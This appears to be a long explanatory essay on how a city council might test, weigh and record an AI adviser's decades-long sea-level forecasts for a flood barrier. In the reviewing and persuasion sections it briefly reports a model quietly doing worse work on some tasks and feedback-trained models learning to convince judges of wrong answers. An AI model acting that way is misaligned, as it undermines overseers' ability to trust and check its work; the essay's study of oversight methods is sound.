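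The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.2%, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 20%. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But accuracy varied much less than coherence, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Some of the models had trained on text from after the test dates, which may have helped their accuracy.

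An earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), tested which contradictions matter most by applying ten checks to models of that year, such as GPT-4o. The questions came from forecasting sites or were written from news articles. The table shows how strongly a model's incoherence on some of these checks correlated with a worse Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the check predicted accuracy perfectly, and a negative correlation means that less coherent models were more accurate.

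| Check | What it requires | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of A and of not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either | "A or B" is at least as likely as A or B alone, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy best, and it suits the council because the advice it receives contains many conditions. If the adviser gives an 80% chance of a 50-centimetre rise, and a 30% chance of a flood if that rise happens, it should give a 24% chance of both. If it gives 10% when asked separately, at least one of the three estimates is wrong.

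Coherence and accuracy are linked partly because better models do better at both. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those for all ten checks combined. A second measure of incoherence had stronger correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. All the questions came due within a few months, so neither result shows that coherence predicts accuracy over decades. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that come due by 2028, which will allow a somewhat longer test.

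A forecaster can be coherent without knowing anything about the subject. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, and someone who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a model by adjusting its answers until they agreed with one another. This made the model more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. If developers train models to pass these checks, Goodhart's law will apply here too, and passing will become weaker evidence of accuracy.

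How the council asks its questions also affects how much incoherence it finds. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost disappeared, presumably because it could make the answers add up. The council should therefore ask for related probabilities in separate conversations if it wants to find contradictions, and together if it wants the most coherent figures. For a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the model's incoherence was 0.7–0.8%, which was higher than for the next day but no worse at ten years than at two.

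### Asking the same question another way

A good adviser's recommendation should stay the same when the council changes something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question, and should be able to change when the facts do. The council needs to test for both, because an adviser that recommends a barrier to every city will pass any test that only rewords the question.

Irrelevant details in a question can make a model's answers much less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added remarks such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" to their questions, and most of these remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. The worst were an expression of optimism and a guess from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting, which could raise incoherence about tenfold. A council that mentions its hopes for the barrier may therefore get less coherent probabilities.

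The recommendation can also shift even when the model's probability estimates barely change. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant pictures before asking them to choose between a safe and a risky investment. Cheerful pictures raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' estimates of the chance that the risky investment was good. Newer models may not solve this. *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that advanced models often answer questions about beliefs rationally, but their answers to questions about preferences become more like people's as models improve. The council should therefore test the final recommendation as well as the forecasts behind it.

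The order of the options matters too. Language models consistently favour the first option in a question, according to research by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia described by Columbia Business School. To test for this, the council can put "build now" first half the time and "wait" first the other half. If the adviser recommends building in 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, the order is affecting the answer more than the facts about the estuary are. But some instability is reasonable when the options are nearly equal. At a discount rate of about 2.3% the two options cost the same, so a small change in the adviser's assumptions could easily reverse its choice.

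It can even be a bad sign when a model's advice stays the same after the question is reworded. Researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two business strategies, such as using technology to replace workers or to help them. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that across 15,000 simulations the models usually favoured the same strategy, whatever the company's situation. They often kept this preference when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. The researchers, who summarised the work in *Harvard Business Review*, call such advice "trendslop" and think the models are repeating fashionable ideas from their training text.

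When an adviser gives the same advice across cases, the details of each case had little influence on it. The advice could still be right, since a fashionable strategy could suit most companies. The council can check whether its adviser responds to such details by asking it about invented estuaries where waiting is clearly better than building a barrier, for instance because the sea is barely rising and the district is nearly empty. If the adviser still recommends a barrier, its advice to the real city is worth little.

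### The same budget for Spain and Germany

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) tested whether advice on public budgets changes with the country. It asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 72 categories in 12 areas. It described the main problems of Spain and Germany and asked each model six times about each country.

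GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost the same budget for both countries. Claude adapted most, giving pensions 25.6% in Spain and 19.7% in Germany, and health 22.4% in Spain and 25.7% in Germany. Repeated answers about one country could also vary widely. DeepSeek gave health in Spain anywhere from 7% to 24% of the budget, which an official who asked only once wouldn't have noticed.

Compared with actual European spending, all four models also gave too little to pensions and too much to housing. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that this is because people talk more about housing crises than about pensions. A simpler explanation is that the models tended to spread the money evenly across the listed categories. The last column of the table, which is not in the original, shows what each area would get if every category received the same amount.

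| Area | Models' average | Actual European spending | Equal amount per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 14–15% | 40–45% | 7% |
| Health | 19% | 25–30% | 15% |
| Employment | 11% | 5–6% | 10% |
| Housing | 8–9% | 1–3% | 10% |

In all four areas, the models' average is closer to an equal split than to actual spending. The models may have been partly spreading money evenly across the list, which a tester could check by splitting pensions into more categories and asking again. Actual spending reflects pension promises that a government can't easily break, so a budget that gives pensions a third of their present share isn't usable advice. Actual spending still isn't necessarily the right answer, since a government might want to spend more on housing.

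### When a model is asked to think long-term

Asking an adviser to focus on the long term may bring out its own opinions. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) created 100 imaginary American voters and had four models vote for them on policies such as immigration and the minimum wage. The models first predicted how each voter would vote. They then estimated how much the voter would gain or lose from each policy, either in five-year steps over 30 years or in the short and long term, and the researchers calculated a vote from these estimates.

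On policies that experts disagree about, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's own stated view. GPT-4o's votes matched its own view 63% of the time when it predicted what voters wanted, and 83% of the time when the calculation emphasised their long-term interests. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 57% and 72%. Averaged over the four models, the match rate rose most for votes cast on behalf of Republican voters, from 19% to 62%.

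On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, the long-term votes usually moved towards the expert view. Either good reasoning about the future or a shift towards the models' own opinions could explain this, because the models already shared the experts' view on all those subjects. Nobody knows whether any of the 30-year estimates were right. Fulay and colleagues also reversed the wording of every policy, and GPT-4o mini's support for genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the phrasing.

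The council can make a similar comparison by first asking the adviser whether coastal cities in general should build barriers, without giving it any facts about this one, and then asking again with the full file. If the answer and the reasons are the same both times, the adviser may have ignored the file. An adviser that favours barriers in general can still be right about this estuary, but it should be able to name the facts that would have changed its answer.

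### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Another check is whether other skilled forecasters would reach the same answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward honest work on questions that nobody can settle. An organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate, then pays each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If the other group is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer is usually to work out the truth.

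The method fails if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. A quick search suggests 100 million, while serious work suggests 500 million. If all three expect the others to do a quick search, each does best by answering 100 million. But if they know that one of them always does the serious work, the other two must do it as well to match that answer.

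Forecasters also have a reason to leave out what only they know. Someone who finds an obscure report on the estuary's geology will ignore it if the other group is unlikely to have seen it. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance is higher if they search in the same places, because they will then tend to miss the same reports.

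Karger and colleagues tested the method with 1,284 people and ten questions on topics such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases. One group could win money for being close to the real outcome, another for being close to superforecasters' answers, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. When the researchers scored the full range of each forecast, the first group did slightly better than the second.

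All the outcomes were less than a month away, so the test shows that the method makes people work harder, but not that they can forecast decades ahead. The test also used an easier version of the method. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that people have a stronger reason to be truthful when they predict a more skilled group than when they predict their equals. For a question about 2076, nobody knows which group is more skilled.

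In a second study, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. They had to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately, so they didn't need to guess what kind of crisis would lead a government to adopt it. Karger and colleagues report that the teams converged on recommendations that still look sound in hindsight. The council could use the same design to compare building now with waiting, a comparison that no single outcome can provide.

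The organisers of the 2022 existential-risk tournament asked participants to predict other people's forecasts on questions with much longer horizons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who did worst put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who understand opposing arguments may well judge them better. But someone with unusual views may predict badly by assuming that others share them, and an unusual view can be right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider the method valuable even if it brings only modest gains, and only for forecasts one to five years ahead.

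### Why agreement between AI models proves less

Replacing the human groups with AI models would save money, but models can agree because they share an error, since they learn from much of the same text. Published energy projections underestimated solar power for years, so models trained on them could all have repeated the mistake and confirmed each other's answers. Rewarding models for matching would make this worse, since each could earn the reward by giving the most common answer in the text they share.

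*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that people who consult the same three to five major models may have far fewer independent opinions than they think. By the formula for correlated outcomes, five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Choosing models from different countries doesn't guarantee independence. In the budget study, the budgets that Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, proposed for Spain had a correlation of 0.99.

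Using a different kind of AI as a judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models tended to make the same errors as systems built specifically to make decisions. This remained true of each company's more advanced versions.

The council can make agreement more informative by giving advisers different evidence. One could see only the tide-gauge records and storm history, and another only the costs and delays of past barriers. The council should also include advisers such as the harbour's engineers, who know things that published text leaves out. Disagreement between models is still useful, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong.

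### Forecasting how a later AI will judge the advice

Another proposal is to let a future AI judge the advice. The adviser makes its recommendation today, and the council agrees that in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator of the time will rate it on a numerical scale. Forecasters, human or AI, predict that rating now. If they expect "build now" to get 8 out of 10 and "wait" to get 5, the council can use that comparison immediately, and it can score the forecasters in 2036 instead of 2076.

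Unlike anyone today, the later judge would know what the barrier had cost so far and how fast the sea had risen, and it could estimate what would have happened if the city had waited. It wouldn't need to rate every recommendation. If the council collects forecasts on 100 recommendations and picks 10 at random for the judge, the forecasters have to take all 100 seriously because they don't know which 10 the judge will rate.

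But the forecasters would be predicting the future judge's opinion, which it will give before anyone knows whether the district floods in 2076. If the judge was trained on the same text as today's adviser, or on the adviser's own reports, it could share the adviser's mistakes and rate bad advice highly. Forecasters who expected this would have to predict a high rating, even if they knew the advice was bad.

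The choice of judge is another weakness, because an AI might become the most trusted by being good at winning trust rather than at judging advice. The council should write down now how its successors will choose the judge, and require candidates to do well at judging past decisions whose results are known. It can also rehearse the method by having forecasters predict how a current model will rate plans written by a 2024 model, then having the current model rate them. This would test whether forecasters can predict such ratings, but not whether the ratings are any good.

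### Reviewing the reasoning step by step

Reviewers can also list the steps in the argument for a recommendation, from the rate of melting ice to the cost of a flood, and give each step to someone who can check it. Small doubts add up. If the case for a flood barrier depends on eight independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all eight are right is only 66%. Not every mistake changes the recommendation, so reviewers should rerun the calculation with each doubtful step altered to see which ones do.

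The council can test its reviewers by planting mistakes. Suppose it adds 10 to a copy of the report, and the reviewers find 7 of them along with 14 genuine ones. They seem to catch about 70% of mistakes, so the report probably contained about 20 genuine ones, of which about 6 remain. These estimates are too low if the genuine mistakes are harder to spot than the planted ones, which is likely when the AI's advice draws on knowledge the reviewers lack.

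Reviewers can also check only what the adviser wrote. A report can be correct at every step and still leave out a cheaper design, or the possibility that insurers abandon the district. The adviser may also have put in less effort than it could have. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so. The council should therefore ask other advisers to draw up their own plans before they see this one, then compare the plans to find what each left out.

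### Debate between models

Debate gives an adviser an opponent with a reason to find gaps in its argument. One model argues for building now, for example, and another for waiting. Each replies to the other, and a judge who knows less than either model decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping it would be easier to expose a false argument than to defend one. The judge would only have to decide whether a flaw the opponent pointed out is real, instead of searching a long report for it.

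Experiments suggest that debate can help weaker judges. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories. The judges couldn't read the stories, but they could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

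In those debates, a debater could quote the passage in the story that proved the answer, but no document records the sea level of 2076. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no information the judge lacked. Debate is therefore most promising for the parts of the advice that evidence can settle today, such as what past barriers cost. A debate can clarify the ethical choice behind the discount rate, but neither side can prove the other wrong.

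Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same problems, so the council should let engineers and residents add their own objections. It should run each debate twice, with the models switching sides the second time. If the same model wins both times, the judge is probably responding to that model's debating skill rather than the merits of the barrier.

### How approval can reward persuasion

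Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which teaches a model to produce whatever gets high ratings. A better plan usually gets a higher rating, but so does a more convincing account of a bad plan. Making a bad plan sound convincing often fails when judges can easily check the work, but it may be easier than improving the plan when the results are decades away.

Suppose half of an adviser's plans are flawed, and judges approve 90% of the sound plans and 30% of the flawed ones. They approve 60% of plans overall, and a quarter of those they approve are flawed. Then training makes the adviser's writing more persuasive without improving its plans, and judges approve 80% of the flawed ones. The overall approval rate rises to 85%, which looks like progress, but 47% of the approved plans are now flawed.

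Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. People with only a few minutes to check an answer became more likely to accept wrong ones. The training rewarded whatever had persuaded the judges, so the models could learn to mislead people without intending to.

The council can't change how the developer trained its adviser, but it can reduce the influence of good writing on its decision. One group of reviewers could read the full report and another only the list of claims, the calculations and the sources. If the first group favors the barrier much more strongly, the council should find out which passage persuaded them and check the evidence for it.

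## Deciding how far to follow advice that remains unproven

After all these checks, the council still won't know whether the adviser's 80% probability for the high sea-level path is right, but it can act on part of the advice without accepting all of it. The evidence it needs for each step depends on how much it would lose if the advice were wrong, and how much of that it could recover. Reading the harbour gauge more often costs almost nothing, so a plausible suggestion is reason enough. Buying land for a barrier costs more, but the city can resell the land. It couldn't resell a finished barrier, so the council should ask for much stronger evidence before signing a contract to build one.

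### The probability at which the choice changes

The council can work out how likely the high path must be for building now to pay. Building now costs 6 billion whatever the sea does. Waiting costs 1 billion for higher embankments. If the high path occurs, the city also pays 7 billion for a barrier in 15 years and suffers extra flood losses worth 4 billion today. At a discount rate of 3%, the later barrier costs 4.5 billion in today's money. Assume for now that the council will know by then which path the sea is on, and will build only if it is the high one. If p is the probability of the high path, the expected cost of waiting, in billions, is

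1 + p × (4.5 + 4) = 1 + 8.5p

This equals 6 when p is about 59%. Below that, waiting is cheaper.

At the adviser's 80%, waiting costs 7.8 billion, so building now saves 1.8 billion. Suppose reviewers then hindcast the sea-level model behind that figure, using only data from before 1990 to estimate the chance of a large rise by 2020 at 40 other harbours. The model puts the chance at about 80% for each harbour, but only 20 of them had a large rise. If the council therefore lowers the adviser's figure to 50%, waiting costs 5.25 billion, which is 0.75 billion less than building now, so the recommendation reverses even though the cost estimates haven't changed.

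The earlier rule for moving an adviser's probability towards the base rate gives the same result. With a base rate of 30%, an adjusted probability of 50% implies that k, the weight on the adviser's information, is 0.4. Building now is worthwhile only if k is above about 0.58, so the council needs to know just which side of that threshold k is on.

The hindcast isn't conclusive, because forty harbours on the same seas may provide only a handful of independent tests. If the flood losses stay at 4 billion, the break-even probability rises from 52% at a discount rate of 1.5% to 68% at 5%. Because 50% is below that range and 80% is above it, the choice at any of these rates still depends on which of those two figures the council believes.

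The assumption that the council will know the path in 15 years matters just as much. Suppose the gauge readings are still ambiguous in 2041 and the city builds the barrier to be safe. At 50%, waiting then has an expected cost of 1 + 4.5 + (0.5 × 4) = 7.5 billion, and building now would have been cheaper. Waiting has the lower expected cost only if the chance that the path will be clear by then is at least two in three. That is far from certain, since the adviser's forecast depends on the rise speeding up later.

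### Which further check is worth paying for

A further check is useful only if one of its possible results would change the decision. At 50% the council would wait, so a useful check must be able to raise the probability above 59%. The table compares two checks, using invented reliability figures.

| | Asking a second language model | New study of melting ice and sinking land |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the high path is coming | 60% | 80% |
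| Chance of a warning if it isn't | 50% | 30% |
| Probability of the high path after a warning | 55% | 73% |
| Probability after no warning | 44% | 22% |
| Most the council should pay | Nothing | 0.65 billion |

The second model has probably read much the same text as the first, so its opinion changes the probability very little, and the council would wait whatever that model answered. The study has a 55% chance of giving a warning, in which case the council would build for 6 billion. Otherwise it would wait, at an expected cost of 2.9 billion. The average is 4.6 billion, compared with 5.25 billion without the study. That saves about 650 million, so the study would be well worth buying even at 50 million.

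An independent estimate of the flood losses could also change the decision because, at 50%, building now becomes cheaper if those losses exceed 5.5 billion. A more precise construction estimate is less likely to change it. If barriers cost 20% more than expected, waiting looks even better, because the city would certainly pay the extra if it built now but might never pay it if it waited.

### Plans that hold up in many futures

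Robust decision making is a way to choose a plan when people can't agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out at the RAND Corporation in 2003. Analysts run each candidate plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the conditions in which it does badly, and change the plan to do better in them. They prefer a plan that does tolerably well in most futures to one that is best in the most likely future and terrible in others.

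One measure they use is regret, the cost of a plan in a given future minus the cost of the best plan for that future. Suppose the city's engineers suggest a third plan, to raise the embankments and also spend 0.3 billion now on designs, permits and land for a barrier. If the city later built the barrier, it could open sooner, cutting the extra flood losses from 4 billion to 2.5 billion.

| Plan (costs in billions) | Cost on the low path | Cost on the high path | Largest regret | Average cost at 50% | Average cost at 80% |
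|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 1 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 7.8 |
| Wait and prepare | 1.3 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 6.9 |

Preparing has the smallest "largest regret", which can be worked out without a probability. It is also the cheapest plan if p is 50%. Its expected cost is 1.3 + 7p billion, so building now is cheaper only when p is above about 67%. If the adviser's 80% is right, preparing as protection against bad advice costs 0.9 billion more on average than building now.

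The result also depends on which futures the analysts include, and two are far too few. An AI adviser could help even if the council doesn't trust its forecasts. The council can ask it to search for futures in which the plan it recommended fails, and engineers can check each one.

The Netherlands recently tested its flood defences in a similar way. *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), a letter from the infrastructure minister to parliament, describes six years of research that tested the present approach against fixed sea level rises of 0.5 to 5 metres, regardless of when each might occur. The researchers chose this design in 2019 because climate scenarios keep changing. When climate researchers dropped the highest emissions scenario in 2026, the findings still held and only the estimated dates might move, according to an internal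 note (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026).

The researchers found that dikes and movable storm barriers can technically cope with a rise of at least 3 metres, provided the country has enough space, sand, clay, money and workers. At 1 metre, 60% of the main defences, more than 2,100 kilometres, would have to be higher and wider than in 2050. Other parts of the system reach their limits much sooner. At IJmuiden, on the North Sea coast, pumps will have to start replacing natural drainage after a rise of only 0.4 metres.

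The council could put its question to the adviser in the same form, asking what the city should do at a rise of 30, 50 or 80 centimetres and, separately, when each might come. If the adviser is wrong about the dates, its advice on what to do at each level may still be useful.

### Stages, signposts and decision dates

Adaptive pathways turn such thresholds into a timetable. Planners divide a long plan into stages, keep several later options open, and choose signposts, which are observations that will trigger a review or change of plan. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a widely used version in 2013. The most important date in it comes from a simple subtraction:

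latest decision date = date the new defence is needed − time to plan and build it

London has used this approach since 2012. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan covers the future of the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river that protects the city from storm surges, and of the surrounding defences. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, describes in *Taking an adaptive approach* how it checks population, homes, habitats, sea level and the condition of the defences every five years. It updates the plan every ten. The first full update appeared in 2023, and the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes.

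| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose a long-term replacement or upgrade by | 2050 | 2040 |
| Time to plan downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Long-term options | Two favourites | All still open |
| Expected loss of tidal habitat by 2105 | 1,200 hectares | 598 hectares |

The 15-year change to the first deadline came from a signpost. Engineers need time between closures to maintain the barrier, so it should close no more than 50 times a year on average. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a program that simulates future tides, surges and river flows many times and counts the closures. Because of its results, planners decided to raise the upstream defences sooner, which will let them leave the gates open at higher tides. The signpost was a projection, so they could act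 decades before the barrier reached its limit, but they are also relying on another long-range forecast.

Keeping the options open seems to have been sensible. The agency's economic review found that the options now differ much less in costs and benefits than they did in 2012. If the agency had committed to one of its two favourites then, it would have given up alternatives that now look about as good.

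The timetable may still be too slow. In August 2026, senior agency officials told the *Financial Times* that London might need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060 instead of 2070. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that it could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion, compared with earlier public estimates of £6–9 billion. If construction takes 30 years, the decision is needed between 2020 and 2030, so the official date of 2040 could be 10 to 20 years too late. The *Financial Times* also reported that closures of the existing barrier could reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the upstream defences.

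Thirty years is the upper estimate, and the agency hasn't publicly confirmed the new dates. An agency director, quoted in The Greenwich Wire (2026), replied only that it was "actively assessing options". But the original barrier also took about three decades, from the flood of 1953 to the opening in 1984. Reviews every five or ten years can reveal a problem but leave too little time to fix it. Our city should therefore set its decision date several years earlier than the subtraction suggests.

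### What the second Dutch review changed

The Dutch Delta Programme, which covers flood protection, fresh water and adapting land use to the climate, reviews its strategy every six years. *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from the regional water authority HHNK, explains that reviewers sort existing choices into those to keep, those to improve, those to adjust, and those that need an alternative prepared.

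The head of the programme, Co Verdaas, presented the second review on 7 September 2026 and concluded that carrying on as before was not an option. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that Verdaas wants to raise water spending from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%. The review also calls for billions of euros in new pumps and for farmers in some areas to change their crops as the water gets saltier.

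The review covers more than flood defence, which is why it seems to contradict the finding in the minister's letter, written less than three months earlier, that rising seas would not force a change of flood-defence strategy this century. Dikes and barriers can cope with much higher seas, but drainage and freshwater supplies are already under strain. The council should likewise ask what a "robust" plan would protect, because a barrier that keeps the district dry for a century could still leave it without affordable insurance.

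The Dutch are also starting early on their own ageing barriers. According to the minister's letter, the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam is expected to need replacing between 2070 and 2100, because of its age rather than the rising sea. The review recommends preparing now. That leaves at least 44 years to prepare, much longer than London may have.

Nobody can show that the Thames plan or the Dutch delta plan protects people better than a fixed plan would have, because each place can follow only one plan. The reviews show that officials will bring dates forward and ask for more money when the evidence changes, but not whether they then get the work done.

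### The case against caution

Waiting can cost more than the calculation allows for. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) examined Delta Programme measures planned for 2015–2021. Nearly three-quarters ran late, and those in the main rivers and lakes were three years late on average. The whole set cost €513 million, 40% over budget, and delayed measures almost always cost more than planned. This may be partly because difficult projects tend to be both late and expensive. Still, the minister had considered these measures easy to achieve, so the council can't assume that a barrier it postpones to 2041 will start on time.

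One of the late measures, a system for continuously measuring the flow in part of the Rhine, was delayed by four years. Adaptive plans depend on measurements like this, so if the city waits for a signpost but doesn't pay for the gauges needed to detect it, it has only postponed the decision.

Some choices can't be carried out in stages. A half-built barrier doesn't keep water out, and a city can't sensibly move every second house in a street. Waiting can also remove options. If the embankments make the district look safe, developers may build several thousand more homes there, and moving it inland, which was difficult in 2026, could be politically impossible by 2041. The council would have to restrict new building in the meantime, which is another drawback of waiting.

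Rejecting unproven AI advice is also less cautious than it sounds if the council then follows unproven human advice. When engineers designed the Thames Barrier, planners expected it to close two or three times a year. It has closed six or seven times a year on average since the mid-2000s, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, and 50 times in the wet winter of 2013–14. Some of those closures were for river floods, so the error wasn't only about the sea. But maintenance planners needed to know the total, which was more than twice what they had expected.

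### Comparing the adviser with the people it would replace

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as excellent human forecasters over weeks and months, but neither has a useful record over 50 years. The differences between them that matter to the council are in areas other than forecasting accuracy.

An experienced harbour engineer has seen several projects through from design to final bill, knows which quay is sinking, and may lose a licence over a negligent report, but may also work for a firm that hopes to design the barrier. An AI adviser can answer the same question a hundred times and advise hundreds of simulated estuaries before the council meets, which no engineer could do. But its developer will probably retire it within a year or two. If fifty cities consult the same model, one mistake about melting ice could put fifty barriers in the wrong place, whereas fifty engineers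 would probably make somewhat different mistakes.

To compare the engineers and the AI directly, the council should give both the same file and collect both sets of claims before either sees the other's. It can then score both in the simulated estuaries and on every claim that comes due. Suppose the engineers give the high path a probability of 45% and the AI gives it 80%. Their average is 62.5%, just below the 67% at which building now beats waiting and preparing. With 6 billion at stake, the council should find out why they disagree rather than rely on the average. The AI's figure deserves more weight if it used a newer study of Antarctic ice that the engineers hadn't read, and less if it overlooked their survey of the harbour floor.

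For small, reversible steps, the council can reasonably follow whichever adviser is cheaper. Before it commits to the barrier, it should ask for a case that persuades the engineers too, and each engineer should take responsibility by name for the parts they have checked.

### What overseers should keep

Most of the councillors will have left office by 2041, so their successors will depend on the written record. Regulators could require conditional permission and follow-up trials for drugs under accelerated approval, but a city has to create its own version. The simplest is a public register with an entry for every important claim. One entry might look like this:

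| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The harbour gauge averages at least 50 cm higher over 2071–2075 than over 2021–2025 |
| Date and source | December 2026; exact model version, prompt and all answers stored |
| Probability | Adviser 80%; council's adjusted figure 50%, because of the hindcast |
| Decision it supports | Build now if above 67%; otherwise wait and prepare |
| Named reviewers | One oceanographer and one engineer, each with a signed opinion |
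| Signpost | A rise of 10 cm by 2036–2040, or a clear acceleration before then |
| Next review | 2031, or within six months of the signpost |
| Outcome | Open until 2076 |

The council's own figure belongs there because the council can be wrong too. If sea level does follow the high path, a later reader should be able to see that the adviser's figure was closer and that the council overruled it.

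The register also needs rules for consulting newer models. Without them, an official who dislikes the advice can keep asking new systems until one gives the answer they want. The council could allow re-asking only at scheduled reviews or when a signpost is reached, and record every answer. Each new model should first get the original file from 2026, and then the updated one. Suppose the new model gives 65% with the original file and 45% with the updated one. Changing the model then accounts for the fall from 80% to 65%, and new evidence accounts for the rest. The second change deserves more attention, because the reviewers can examine the evidence themselves.

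The council shouldn't automatically change the plan when a new model gives a new answer. It should first recalculate the break-even point, leaving out money it has already spent, and reconsider the plan only if the new probability is on the other side of that point. Before the council reconsiders, the reviewers should check the new model as thoroughly as they checked the old one.

Governments have begun to require parts of this. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep people accountable for it. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Australia's revised policy on AI in government, in force since December 2025, requires agencies to keep a register of significant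 AI uses and name someone accountable for each.

These rules suit a system that makes many similar decisions, such as screening benefit claims, because monitoring soon reveals its mistakes. They suit a single recommendation about a barrier less well. An agency could argue that its engineers' review was the principal basis for the decision and that the AI only helped. Even an agency that follows the rules fully could list the adviser in its register but none of the adviser's forecasts. Neither set of rules requires anyone to score a forecast in 2076.

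The council should require an outside body to publish a yearly list of all the AI's claims whose dates have passed, both right and wrong, so that readers can see the error rate as well as the worst examples. The list should also include claims that nobody can score because the city chose another option. The Netherlands Court of Audit already does something similar when it publishes delays in the government's water programme. The same requirement should cover the engineers' forecasts, so that the next council can compare the records of both kinds of adviser.
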